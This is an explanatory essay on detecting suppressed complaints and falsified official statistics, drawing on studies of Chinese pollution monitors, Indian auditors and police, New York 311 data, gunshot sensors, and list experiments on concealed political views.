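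Only some cities had cheated. Of the 74 with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically clear jump, and poorer and dirtier cities were more likely to show one. The cheating also centred on PM10, which determined the old air pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials gained most by under-reporting it. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent at automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. As with thefts above and below the $50 line in Washington, comparing a figure that officials had little reason to alter with one that they had a reason to alter helped to expose the manipulation.

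The low readings probably also kept people calm. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled just after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. False readings make people less likely to notice a problem, which is the first step towards complaining about it. But the government was publicising air pollution more at the same time, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the publicity from that of the corrected figures. In the journal version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) still concluded that the poor information had plausibly done the public real harm.

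The team also trained a neural network to predict PM10 from satellite data and weather, using only readings from after automation, and then applied it to the earlier period. Its estimates were on average 29 per cent higher than the official figures. This is an inexpensive way to check old records, but the training data would include any tampering that continued after automation. Some tampering did continue, and Chinese officials later caught local staff spraying water near the sensors and, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers.

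### Making auditors independent

The accuracy of direct measurements depends heavily on who pays the people who take them. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report by a private auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its emissions. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which at most of them would not have covered the cost of measuring emissions properly. Some auditors presumably took no readings.

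Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The new system covered 233 of them, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. It had four parts:

- **Assignment.** Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random, so it could not shop around for a friendly one.
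- **Payment.** A central fund paid a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Reward for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

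Back-checks showed that 29 per cent of auditors' readings at factories under the old system falsely put the factory within the legal limit, often just within it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to file such a reading. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system had not simply attracted dishonest people.

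An independent survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution at the treated factories had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Better measurement led to redress here because the regulator had power and acted on the results. It might not have done so under an office like the Lakeville bureau, which could not close a factory.

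The experiment introduced the four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most, though other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Unlike assignment and payment, the back-checks give the regulator a sample of readings with a known error. Machine-learning researchers make similar use of trusted cases, where tampering is impossible or intensive checking has ruled it out.

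China tried a similar separation, but some city governments got around it. In 2016 the central government transferred the operation of air monitors from the cities to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and spread each firm's work over several provinces, so that none would get too close to one city's officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began to give other contracts, mainly for additional monitoring, to the firms that ran their official monitors. The probability of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to contracts with the other five firms, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase occurred in cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 congress, and so still eligible for promotion. There was no effect in cities with older secretaries.

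After a city signed one of these contracts, the pollution that its monitors reported fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while satellite estimates of the surrounding air did not change. This comparison is not decisive on its own, because satellite estimates are much less precise than ground readings and could miss a small real improvement, and because cities chose whether to sign. But the pattern of penalties is also consistent with manipulated readings. Penalties for air pollution rose at the generally smaller plants 30 to 45 kilometres from the nearest monitor. They did not rise at the plants within 15 kilometres, which affected the readings and where an honest effort to improve them would have started. Penalties for water and noise pollution showed no such shift.

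Fisman and colleagues also rejected a more detailed set of satellite estimates, because its makers had used machine learning to combine satellite data with the official ground readings. Checking the monitors against those estimates would mean comparing the monitors partly with themselves. Anyone who commissions an AI system to audit a public service should likewise check whether its training data include the service's own figures.

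The episode also suggests that having someone else pay for an audit is not enough to make the auditor independent, because an auditor who hopes for other work from the office it audits has a reason to please that office. The central government could have barred the firms from taking other contracts in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suspect that it didn't because fewer firms would then have bid for the monitoring work.

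### What the instruments miss

Even an accurate measure of a problem may cover only part of the grievance. The auditors in Java checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. The average likelihood for all households was 30 per cent. Olken tends to see these jobs as a substitute for the theft that the audits had made harder, though he accepts that relatives may have been more reliable workers. A villager who lost one of those jobs to the project head's nephew had a new grievance, even though core samples showed a better road.

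In Gary and East Chicago, each pollution measurement may be correct and still miss the problem. Marktown, a small community in East Chicago, lies among two steel companies' plants and an oil refinery. E&E News' *Biden's other green promise* describes how regulators usually grant each plant its permit separately, without considering the plants' combined pollution. Residents breathe all of that pollution, so they have good reason to complain about their air even if every individual reading is within its limit. Activists have pressed regulators for years to assess the cumulative impact.

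Officials also decide what to measure. In the early 1950s, people in Avalon, a Pennsylvania town near a coke works, were complaining about black, tar-like specks on their laundry and a smell that woke them at night (Undark, 2020). Congress did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1963, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency did not exist until 1970. For years, complaints were better evidence about Avalon's air than any official series, because hardly anyone in authority was measuring it. An observer who trusts only instruments will tend to overlook problems that officials never chose to measure. Cheap sensors reduce this risk, and statisticians also use them to estimate how many problems go unreported, but someone still has to decide where to put them.

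Other grievances leave no physical trace. If a clerk mocks a claimant in front of a queue, the claimant may still receive the right pension on the right day, and the payment record will show nothing wrong. Any recordings may preserve the clerk's words, but someone has to judge whether they were demeaning, and the clerk's colleagues are not the best people to do it.

An observer can measure some kinds of unfair procedure. Files may show whether officials gave reasons, kept to their deadlines and treated similar cases alike, and comparing many similar cases can reveal a bias that no single file would show. But the replies in Hu and colleagues' district show how easily officials can meet a deadline without dealing with the problem. An unfair procedure can also produce the right answer. Suppose an official refuses a family a council flat without reading their application, and they would not have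 qualified anyway. The housing figures are correct, but the family has still been wronged. A proper hearing would redress that wrong, even if the family still did not get the flat.

Disagreement about aims is harder still, because the people who complain may accept every measurement. Olken's engineers could check whether a road contained the gravel the village had paid for, but not whether the village should have built a road. A resident who wanted a bridge instead would be just as unhappy after a perfect audit. Two people in Gary could agree on how much soot was in the air and still disagree about how much soot the steelworks was worth. The losing side objects to the decision, which stands whatever the engineers find. Officials can reopen the decision or persuade people to accept it, but there is no physical fault for them to repair.

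A physical measure is better at exposing false calm than at showing that a complaint is unfounded. If complaints about blocked drains fall while the drains are still blocked, repairs did not cause the fall. But even after the drains are cleared, a caller may still be angry that the work took two years, or about what the clerk said when she first rang. An office that closed her case because engineers found the drains clear would be using an accurate measurement to suppress her complaint.

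## Estimating the problems that nobody reports or records

Engineers cannot inspect every drain in a city every month, so an observer usually has to estimate the number of problems from complaints. The total number of complaints is not enough, because it is the number of problems multiplied by the share that are reported and recorded. The observer also needs information that depends on only one of these two factors.

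### The second caller

New York's 311 line receives over 3 million non-emergency reports about city services a year. Suppose it gets 50 reports of dangerous trees from one neighbourhood and 25 from another. The first neighbourhood may have twice as many dangerous trees, or its residents may be more likely to call. Researchers used to assume that problems were equally common everywhere, or built a separate estimate of how common they ought to be. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) avoids both methods by using duplicate reports, the second and third calls about the same tree.

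Once a first call has shown that a problem exists, the speed at which further calls arrive shows how readily people there report such a problem. If a hanging branch draws three more calls in two days, few branches in that street will go unreported for long. If nobody else calls for a month, similar branches nearby may have gone unreported.

The method assumes that reports about a problem arrive independently, at an average of λ (lambda) per day. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. If the problem lasts T days, the chance that somebody reports it is

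1 − exp(−λ × T)

Here T is how long the problem would last if nobody reported it, and the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days. Liu and colleagues call λ the reporting rate, but it is the number of reports per day, which the formula converts into the share of problems that people report.

To estimate λ, an analyst counts the further reports about each known problem from the first report until the inspection, or until a fixed cut-off if the inspector is slow. Suppose inspectors reach three fallen branches 5, 3 and 7 days after the first call about each, and in those periods 2, 0 and 1 more people call. There are 3 further calls in 15 days, so λ is 0.2 per day and the average wait for a first report is five days. The analyst leaves out the first calls because a branch that nobody reported would not be in the data.

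An observer can use this to interpret a falling total. If reports of blocked drains halve but people still make second calls about known blockages as quickly as before, there are probably fewer blockages. If second calls have slowed as well, people are less likely to call about any given blockage.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public sent to New York's parks department between 2017 and 2020. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average wait of 2.2 days before the first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers and pavements, which are harder to see, the waits were 111.3 days in Manhattan and 221.2 days in Queens. If such a root problem would last 60 days before somebody happened to repair it, the chance of a report would be 1 − exp(−60/111.3), or 42 per cent, in Manhattan and 24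 per cent in Queens. If each borough had 1,000 of these problems, the city would hear of about 420 in Manhattan and 240 in Queens, and a map of complaints would make Manhattan's pavements look much worse. Dividing each count by the borough's chance of a report gives the original 1,000.

In a comparison of smaller areas, incidents in downtown Manhattan drew reports at about three times the rate in Queens, even after adjusting for the type of problem, the risk, and the size and condition of the tree. Reporting was faster in densely populated neighbourhoods and in those with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents, and slower where more residents were Black. For the most dangerous trees, about 2 days passed between the start of the problem and the finished work in Manhattan, compared with 14 in Queens. Tracts with faster reporting had, if anything, slightly fewer reported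 incidents per tree, so simple counts would have been a poor guide to which areas were under-reporting. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, though some of the links with income and race differed.

Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, allowed the researchers to check their estimates. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of its usual 200 or so. Since the researchers knew roughly when the trees had come down, they could compare the predicted delays with the real ones. The average delays agreed closely across 30 groups of incidents (a correlation of 0.88), but the correlation for individual incidents was only 0.20. The method can therefore be used to compare neighbourhoods, but it predicts the delay for any one tree poorly.

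Estimating from duplicate reports also works only where several strangers can come across the same problem. It suits potholes and fallen trees but not private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, a late pension or an insult at a counter. The data include only problems that somebody reported, so places where nobody walks are under-represented and the estimate of hidden problems is probably too low. The New York model treats about two-thirds of incidents as ones that could never draw a second report, for instance because an official had marked the tree. If some of them were just hard to notice, the true delays are longer than the estimates. The office also has to log duplicates honestly, because one that wanted to seem well informed could have its own staff phone in the second reports.

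### Microphones and telephone calls

Sensors can count incidents whether or not anyone reports them. More than 150 cities use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones on street lights and buildings whose software detects and locates gunfire and alerts the police. Carr and Doleac (2016), in *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, compared ShotSpotter records from Washington, D.C. and Oakland, California, with 911 calls and reported crimes. For each detected shooting, they estimated the likelihood that it led to a 911 call or a reported crime, as Brookings' *Gun violence in major U.S. cities* explains. Topper, citing this line of research, says people report only 12 per cent of gunfire.

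The same comparison can show whether willingness to call has changed. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, detected gunshots rose sharply in 13 large American cities while 911 calls fell (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2025, *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*). An earlier draft (Ang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this happened in both white and non-white neighbourhoods and lasted longer than the protests. In eight of the cities, Ang and Bencsik found little sign that the conviction of Floyd's murderer brought the calls back.

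The call-to-shot ratio summarises the change in reporting by dividing the number of police-related 911 calls by the number of detected gunshots. It is rough because the calls cover every kind of trouble, so if gunfire doubles and people go on reporting everything as before, the ratio still drops. The fall in reporting is credible because the calls themselves declined and, in a national survey, crime victims also became less likely to tell the police. The 2023 draft attributed this to fear of police harassment, and the published version attributed it to mistrust.

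Mikdash and Zaiour (2021), in *The Impact of Police Shootings on Gun Violence and Civilian Cooperation*, made a tighter comparison of detected and reported shots within Minneapolis, using the timing of police shootings and people's distance from them. Exposure to a police shooting raised gun crime by 3 to 6 per cent but left the number of reported shots unchanged. If gunfire rises 5 per cent and reports stay level, the share of shots that people report falls by almost 5 per cent. As with Secure Communities, the reports alone would have shown no change.

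People disagree about how far to trust the sensors. Piza (2023) found that most studies comparing them with calls judge them accurate, though a few raise concerns, including some by Carr and Doleac themselves. In a review for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, VerBruggen (2025) concludes that few alerts are demonstrably wrong. But police find no evidence of gunfire after many alerts, which proves little either way, since a gunman may leave no casings. Suppose there are 100 alerts and 12 calls, and that all the calls are about real shots. If half the alerts were false, people reported 12 of 50 real shootings, or 24 per cent, rather than the 12 per cent found by counting every alert as real.

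A steady error of this kind distorts the level but not month-to-month comparisons, so a changing error is more serious. If the software mistook a summer's fireworks for gunfire, alerts would rise while calls stayed level, and residents would wrongly appear to have lost faith in the police. VerBruggen also notes that the sensors tend to be where gun violence is worst and that the most serious alerts often come with a 911 call. The 12 per cent figure therefore does not apply to quieter districts, and unreported shootings are probably less serious on average than reported ones.

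### Checking the crime register

Microphones don't pick up crimes such as the theft of a suitcase, so researchers ask a sample of households what crimes they have experienced and compare the answers with the police figures. India had no regular survey of this kind when the police of Rajasthan, a northern state, invited a research team to test reforms. Station chiefs there had a reason to turn victims away, because their superiors judged them on crime rates calculated from the cases their stations registered.

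Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, report that only 29 per cent of crime victims had gone to a police station to report the crime, and that 17 per cent of those failed to get it registered. Together these figures (0.29 × 0.83) suggest that the police registered about 24 of every 100 crimes. The gap varied with the type of crime. The survey found 9.24 times as many thefts as the police had registered and 11.35 times as many robberies, but only 11 per cent more assaults. As with the American grievances, a change in the mix of crimes could therefore change the total by itself. The team did not ask about domestic violence because it doubted that the answers would be accurate.

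Among victims who had not reported, 28 per cent thought the matter unimportant, 20 per cent thought the police could not help and 17 per cent thought the police did not want to. The last two groups matter most to an observer looking for suppression, because they had decided that complaining was useless. A police station that turns people away gives others a reason to decide the same.

A survey counts both the victims who never went to the police and those whom officers turned away, while an audit of the register covers only the second group. HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined whether forces had recorded the crimes that people reported to them. Its final report, *Crime-recording* (2014), found that the police failed to record over 800,000 reported crimes a year, or 19 per cent, and that they recorded too many others and then cancelled them without good reason (Calvin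 2014, *HMIC publishes its report on crime recording*). HMIC had already found 14 unrecorded rapes in its interim results from 13 forces. In one case social services told police that a father had hit his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon and bruised him, and the police recorded no crime.

The inspectors blamed poor knowledge of the rules, inadequate training and weak supervision. According to Public Sector Executive, a trade magazine, they rejected claims that officers were under pressure to manipulate the figures. But they also surveyed over 17,000 officers and staff, and 39 per cent of those who decided whether to record a crime reported performance and other pressures. A crime is missing from the register whether someone misunderstood the rules or wanted better figures, so the audit is much better evidence of how many crimes went unrecorded than of anyone's motives.

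If a police force goes from recording 81 per cent of reported crimes to recording all of them, its recorded crime rises by 23 per cent even if no more crimes are committed. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* praised Kent and Merseyside for acting quickly to improve after the inspections, so a rise in their figures would not by itself have shown more crime.

### Planted complaints

If a constable sends a victim away without writing anything down, an auditor who inspects the register may find no trace of the complaint. To avoid this problem, Banerjee and colleagues sent local men in ordinary clothes to 150 police stations to report invented crimes, usually the theft of a phone, a suitcase or a bicycle. If the police agreed to register the case, the visitor revealed who he was so that no false case was recorded. If they refused, a supervisor telephoned the station shortly afterwards.

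On the first visits, officers agreed to register about half of the planted complaints, including 92 per cent of the break-ins but only 40 per cent of the stolen phones. Real victims who tried to register a crime had a higher success rate, 83 per cent, because people with minor losses seldom tried. Among victims of thefts worth less than 1,500 rupees, roughly the price of a mobile phone, only 7.4 per cent had tried. The planted complaints therefore showed how officers treated the minor cases that real victims rarely brought.

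The team had meant the visits only to measure police behaviour, but the visits also changed it. Stations were soon discussing them excitedly, so the researchers randomised the order of the visits and studied their effect. After five visits, a station registered close to 75 per cent of the complaints, although the team had promised not to pass the results to officers' superiors. Officers also became more polite.

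The visitors thought that an officer probably suspected they were not real complainants in 3 per cent of cases and possibly did in another 15 per cent. These suspicions did not become more common with repeated visits, as might be expected if the police were learning to spot the visitors, and adjusting for them made no difference to the result. But the visitors were all men with mostly petty stories. A station could start treating young men with stolen phones properly while still turning away a woman who reports her husband, and a programme that always used the same sort of visitor would miss this.

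Unannounced visits also exposed false paperwork. One of the reforms placed volunteer observers in police stations at posted times to watch officers at work. Researchers who visited at those times found an observer on only about 10 per cent of visits, yet stations often had neatly completed attendance books, some in suspiciously consistent handwriting. An evaluator who relied on the books would have reported that the reform was successful.

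### The calls from Rikers

Officials can also keep a complaint out of public view by classifying it as something else. When New Yorkers call 311 about a pothole, the call becomes a "service request", which anyone can follow online until the agency closes it, but calls about the jails on Rikers Island become "customer comments". Blau and Sessions report in *More Than 40k 311 Calls From Rikers Go Into a Black Hole* that 311 logged 40,483 complaints about the jails in 2025. Hotline staff send them through an online form to the commissioner of the Department of Correction, and the comments do not appear in the city's public data. The city does not usually publish what the complaints were about or how long they took to close. A handful reach the public portal each year, and agencies closed those within 18 days on average, without finding any wrongdoing.

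One of the 40,483 came from Angela Kelly, who called in June 2025 after visiting her son Benjamin. He was hallucinating, and she asked the medical staff to change his medication. A clinician went to his cell, but Benjamin refused to see them. He died about two weeks after the visit. The city's jail oversight board found that officials closed the complaint only after his death, without recording any action. An analyst working from the public 311 data could not have found the complaint or the delay.

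The department has described a working system. At a council hearing, a bureau chief said her office receives about 39,000 complaints a year, carries out about 30,000 investigations and takes about 14 days on average, according to citymeetings.nyc's *311 calls related to DOC and complaint resolution process* (2025). She also put the number of calls at about 10,000 a year, but the city records that Blau and Sessions used show more than 30,000 every year since 2021. The two call counts may cover different things, but outsiders cannot check that without the individual records. Some callers do say complaining works. One mother saw things change after she called three times about her son's access to recreation, laundry and mental health care.

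The number of calls also depends on detainees' access to telephones. It began to rise in 2015, when the city made calls free for detainees, so part of the increase reflects easier access. Access has fallen in the most restrictive units, where a defence lawyers' office says detainees now get about six minutes of telephone time a day. The office also says that some of the most serious complaints come from those units, so a fall in calls from them would be no reason to think that conditions had improved.

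New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the administrative code* (2026), introduced in April, is a bill on collecting data about detainees' 311 calls. In the meantime, an observer can use records that the jail does not keep. The Marshall Project's *Hundreds of Calls for Help* (2026) suggests 911 logs, which show when jail staff called for outside help. A surge in emergency responses can point to medical neglect or widespread drug use. These logs can also mislead, since a jail that called ambulances promptly would look worse than one that let people wait.

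### When more complaints are good news

Several of these cases involve counts that go up because an office has improved. The reason may be that people learn from experience whether reporting is worth the effort. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, express this as

R = P × B − C

where R is the reward for reporting a problem, P the probability that the report makes a difference, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost in time and effort. People report when R is positive. After each report they revise their estimate of P, so a repaired street light makes the next report more likely.

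They tested this on FixMyStreet, a British website that passes reports of potholes, graffiti and broken lights to the local council. Between 2007 and 2013, 154,957 people used it to submit 399,364 reports. Users whose first problem was fixed were 57 per cent more likely to submit a second report than users whose first problem was not. Repairs therefore led to more reports, so a council that judged itself by a fall in reports would look worse for making them.

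The 57 per cent is an association, and fixes were not assigned at random. Well-run councils may have residents who are keener to report problems. Users can also mark problems as fixed themselves, so the most committed users may be more likely both to record a fix and to report again. Dipoppa and Grossman (2020), in *The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens' Participation*, also warn that councils' responsiveness is probably not independent of participation, and they used the timing of English local elections to address this.

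Communist governments reached a similar view. *What the Party Wanted to Know* (Dimitrov, 2014) uses some 2,000 Bulgarian Communist Party files to show that the leadership analysed citizens' complaints to find failing policies, track corruption and judge how far people trusted it. In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov said he had expected complaints to rise as the East European regimes approached collapse, but they fell, and party insiders read the fall as a loss of trust. He also cited Xi Zhongxun, a senior Chinese official and Xi Jinping's father, as saying that more complaints meant more people trusted the party.

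Fear probably doesn't explain the fall in complaints, because Dimitrov says that fear in Bulgaria had dropped to very low levels by the 1980s, which should have made complaining easier. He also thinks the leadership knew how unpopular it was but no longer had the money to buy support or the capacity for mass repression. Falling complaints don't show whether a regime will survive. According to *Vertical Accountability in Communist Regimes* (2013), accountability eroded and loyalty declined in both Bulgaria and China before 1989, but Bulgaria's regime collapsed while China's survived by using force.

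China has since made petitioning much easier. Dimitrov told Marquis (2023), in *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’*, that people now submit over half of petitions online in most provinces, and as many as 80 per cent in some. Yet the rate of petitioning has kept falling. In the FixMyStreet model, C has dropped, so P × B must have dropped by more. Either people have fewer problems worth raising or they no longer expect an answer. Dimitrov thinks they no longer expect an answer, because protests rose while petitions declined, and he regards the two as substitutes. His view fits what Hu and colleagues found in the district they studied, where most published petitions brought no direct remedy.

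Dimitrov's collection of 65,000 protests covers only 2013 to 2016, because the authorities detained the man who was gathering the reports. Dimitrov also says that police now stop many protests before they begin, and nobody knows how many. Protests can reveal false calm only while people are able to protest, so once the authorities block them too, a fall in petitions with no rise in protests is very weak evidence of genuine redress.

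### After the first complaint

This suggests a cheap test that needs no sensors or actors, which is to track what people do after their first complaint.

| What people do next | Most natural reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Report a different problem | They found the first report worthwhile | Conditions are getting worse, or they have nowhere else to go |
| Complain again about the same thing | Nobody fixed it | Repairs are slow, or the fault has come back |
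| Go to an ombudsman, a newspaper or the street | They have given up on the office | They lost a fair decision and are contesting it |
| Nothing | None without further evidence | They are content, discouraged, afraid or gone |

Whether one person reports again is weak evidence of whether their first problem was fixed. Suppose 20 per cent of people whose problem remained came back to report something else. Applying the FixMyStreet association, 31.4 per cent of those whose problem was fixed would come back. One user returning would then give a likelihood ratio of 1.57 in favour of a fix. One user never returning would give a ratio of 0.686 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.86, which barely changes the odds.

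A large group is more informative. If 28 per cent of an office's first-time complainants return with a new problem, the office fixed the original problem for about 70 per cent of them, because 28 is about 70 per cent of the way from 20 to 31.4. But this works only if the two return rates are known and stable. A wet winter would give everyone more drains to report, and a district of retired engineers would have a higher baseline than a district of shift workers.

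The test suits services that people need repeatedly, such as street repairs. It is of little use for a pension that goes wrong once in a lifetime. It also fails when people have no choice. Detainees on Rikers may keep calling 311 out of need rather than trust, because guards tell them to use it, according to one defence specialist.

Officials can also manipulate the test once they know about it. In the district Hu and colleagues studied, superiors already appraise officials on the number of repeat petitions, so an official who talks a petitioner out of returning scores as well as one who solves the problem. Rewarding an office for new complaints from satisfied users could instead lead staff to inflate the count by splitting one report into three or entering some themselves. An outside body that held complainants' encrypted identities could follow them across offices without telling any office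 which cases it was watching.

The people who do nothing are still the largest group. At least half of FixMyStreet's users reported only once, and the site's records don't show which of them were content. The direct way to find out is to ask a random sample of people who stopped reporting why they stopped, but this works only if they feel able to answer honestly.

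## Survey methods for people who hide their dissatisfaction

A resident who has given up on getting the council to fix a blocked drain may not want to tell a survey interviewer. She may need a permit from the same council next month, or suspect that the interviewer works for it. If she says she is satisfied, the survey wrongly counts her as satisfied.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you think or want because of social pressure. In his account, people weigh the risk of speaking against the discomfort of lying. If many of them lie, each sees a contented crowd and underestimates how many others are angry. Kuran was writing about the idea by 1987, and he later used it to explain why communist rule in Eastern Europe, which had looked stable, collapsed so quickly.

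Suppose an office has closed 1,000 cases and 300 of the complainants are still dissatisfied. If 180 of them tell the interviewer that they are content, the survey shows 12 per cent dissatisfied instead of 30. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because the same share of them will lie. The survey would also show 12 per cent if the office had solved those 180 people's problems.

### Asking for a number

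A list experiment lets people admit to something without telling the interviewer. It has four steps:

1. The surveyor splits a random sample into two groups by chance.
2. One group gets a short list of four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I drink tea at breakfast". Each person says how many are true of them, but not which.
3. The other group gets a long list, with the same four statements and a sensitive one, such as "The council left my problem unsolved".
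4. The surveyor subtracts the short-list group's average count from the long-list group's.

Because chance decided who got which list, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of people say the council left their problem unsolved. If only 12 per cent admit this when asked directly, about 18 per cent are hiding it. The surveyor cannot tell who they are, because someone who answers "three" may or may not have counted the sensitive statement. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* gives an example from the American South, where averages of 1.95 and 2.37 implied that 42 per cent of respondents would be angry if a black family moved in next door.

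Anyone who answers "five" loses this protection, because they must have agreed with every statement, including the sensitive one. Surveyors therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them. The statements should also be hard to check, so "I consider myself a sports fan" is better than "I attend a sports match once a week".

The harmless statements also make the estimate less precise, because they add random variation to every count. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and 1,600 people are split evenly between the two groups, the standard error is √(1/800 + 1/800), or 0.05, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 10 percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 1,600 people has a margin of about 2 points. A list experiment would need about 19 times as many people, or about 30,000, to match it. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*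 (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If an observer compares list experiments of this size from two different years in one council, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, so a real ten-point fall in dissatisfaction could easily go unnoticed.

### Is Putin popular?

In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used lists to find out whether Russians were lying to pollsters. In January 2015 they showed some respondents the names of three politicians and others the same names plus Vladimir Putin, and asked how many they supported. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies 81 per cent support for Putin, compared with 86 per cent when they asked directly. They concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

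The gap was much larger when Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the exercise in March 2021. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) reports that 63 per cent said directly that they supported Putin, but two different lists gave 40 and 44 per cent. A placebo list produced a similar gap for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. His support was 56 per cent by direct question and 34 per cent by list. The gap for Putin therefore does not show that one Russian in five was hiding opposition.

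The likely cause of these gaps is artificial deflation, in which respondents undercount items more as the list gets longer. The difference between the long-list and short-list averages then comes out too small. Subtracting Castro's gap of 22 points from Putin's gaps of 23 and 19 leaves 1 and −3 points, which is no sign of concealment. In June 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin's gap was 21 points and Castro's was 14. That leaves 7 points, but the margin of error on such a remainder is more than ten.

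Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls implied than that Russians were equally afraid to be frank about him and Castro. They could not rule out some falsification, and they accept that deflation may differ between politicians. They now advise including a placebo in any list experiment about a politician, and say that without one they might have made very strong and possibly very wrong claims.

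Deflation lowers the estimate for whatever statement the surveyor adds, so its effect depends on the wording. It makes support for a leader look insincere, but it would hide real anger if the statement were "The council left my problem unsolved". An observer could run one list with "I am satisfied with how the council handled my case" and another with "I am not satisfied with how the council handled my case". Only one of these can be true of each person, so the two estimates should add up to 100 per cent. If they add up to 80, deflation is probably taking about 10 points from each. This check would miss careless respondents who pick numbers at random, because they pull both estimates towards 50 per cent and leave the sum unchanged.

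### China

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports two online surveys from 2020, each of about 2,000 people. When asked directly in June, 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping and 86 per cent said China's system of government was the best they could think of. In list experiments, the figures were 65 to 70 per cent and just over 50 per cent. The article gives the average gap between the two methods as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another. Both are about double the average gap of 14 points that Blair and colleagues found for support for authoritarian regimes.

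Carter and colleagues call their list estimates an upper bound on support, since some respondents may have feared online surveillance even when giving only a number. But deflation, in which respondents undercount the items on a longer list, would lower the estimates, and the article's main text reports no placebo list to check for it. If Chinese respondents undercounted as much as Russians did in 2021, most of the gap between the direct and list estimates would disappear.

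Their finding on fear has another weakness. They report that 8 per cent gave fear as their reason for not protesting when asked directly, against nearly 40 per cent when asked through lists. The direct question went only to people who had said they would not protest, and they had to choose between fear and support for the government's policies. The lists covered everyone and asked about each reason separately, so a person could count both. Some of the difference must come from these changes in who was asked and how.

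Other list experiments in China found less concealment. According to Carter and colleagues, Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* (2022) found that people overstated their trust in government by 5 to 14 points, and an earlier study by Wenfang Tang found no overstatement. Carter and colleagues attribute Tang's result partly to statements that the authorities could have checked.

Their comparison of ethnic groups may be more useful than the overall level. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. When the list method was used, support for him was about 20 points higher among Han respondents. An auditor who ranked districts by an ordinary satisfaction survey could therefore put the most frightened district at the top. Deflation is a weaker objection here, because it would have to affect minority respondents much more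 than Han respondents to reverse the order.

### Before and after a purge

Sometimes an event changes the risk of speaking while a survey is under way. In September 2006, China's central leadership dismissed Shanghai's popular party secretary, Chen Liangyu, for corruption, though foreign media mostly saw a power struggle. Interviewers for a national survey questioned 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement and 281 after it. Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, compared the two groups, using other provinces to allow for national trends.

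Jiang and Yang compared answers to two sets of survey questions before and after a political purge. The blunt questions covered, for example, whether following the government can never be wrong. The indirect questions covered how happy people were, whether the courts always agreed with the government on major cases, and who had benefited most in the past ten years. After the purge, support on the blunt questions rose by up to 35 per cent of a standard deviation, while what Jiang and Yang call actual support, measured with the indirect questions, fell by 50 to 60 per cent of a standard deviation. After the purge, but not before it, people also expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they could more easily mistake for officials.

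Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, reanalysed the Shanghai answers with latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers. Agreement that following the government is always correct rose from 67 to 83 per cent after the purge. The groups changed as follows:

| Pattern of answers | Before the purge | After the purge |
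|---|---|---|
| Consistently supportive | 63% | 65% |
| Openly critical | 37% | 6% |
| Supportive on blunt questions, critical on others | None found | 29% |

Most of the critics seem to have kept their opinions but stopped voicing them. The evidence is thin, because the samples are small and the 29 per cent combines three clusters with rather different answers. A person can also sincerely trust the government and still want independent courts. Baik and Shen add that the consistent supporters could include people who hide their views on every question, and the method cannot identify them.

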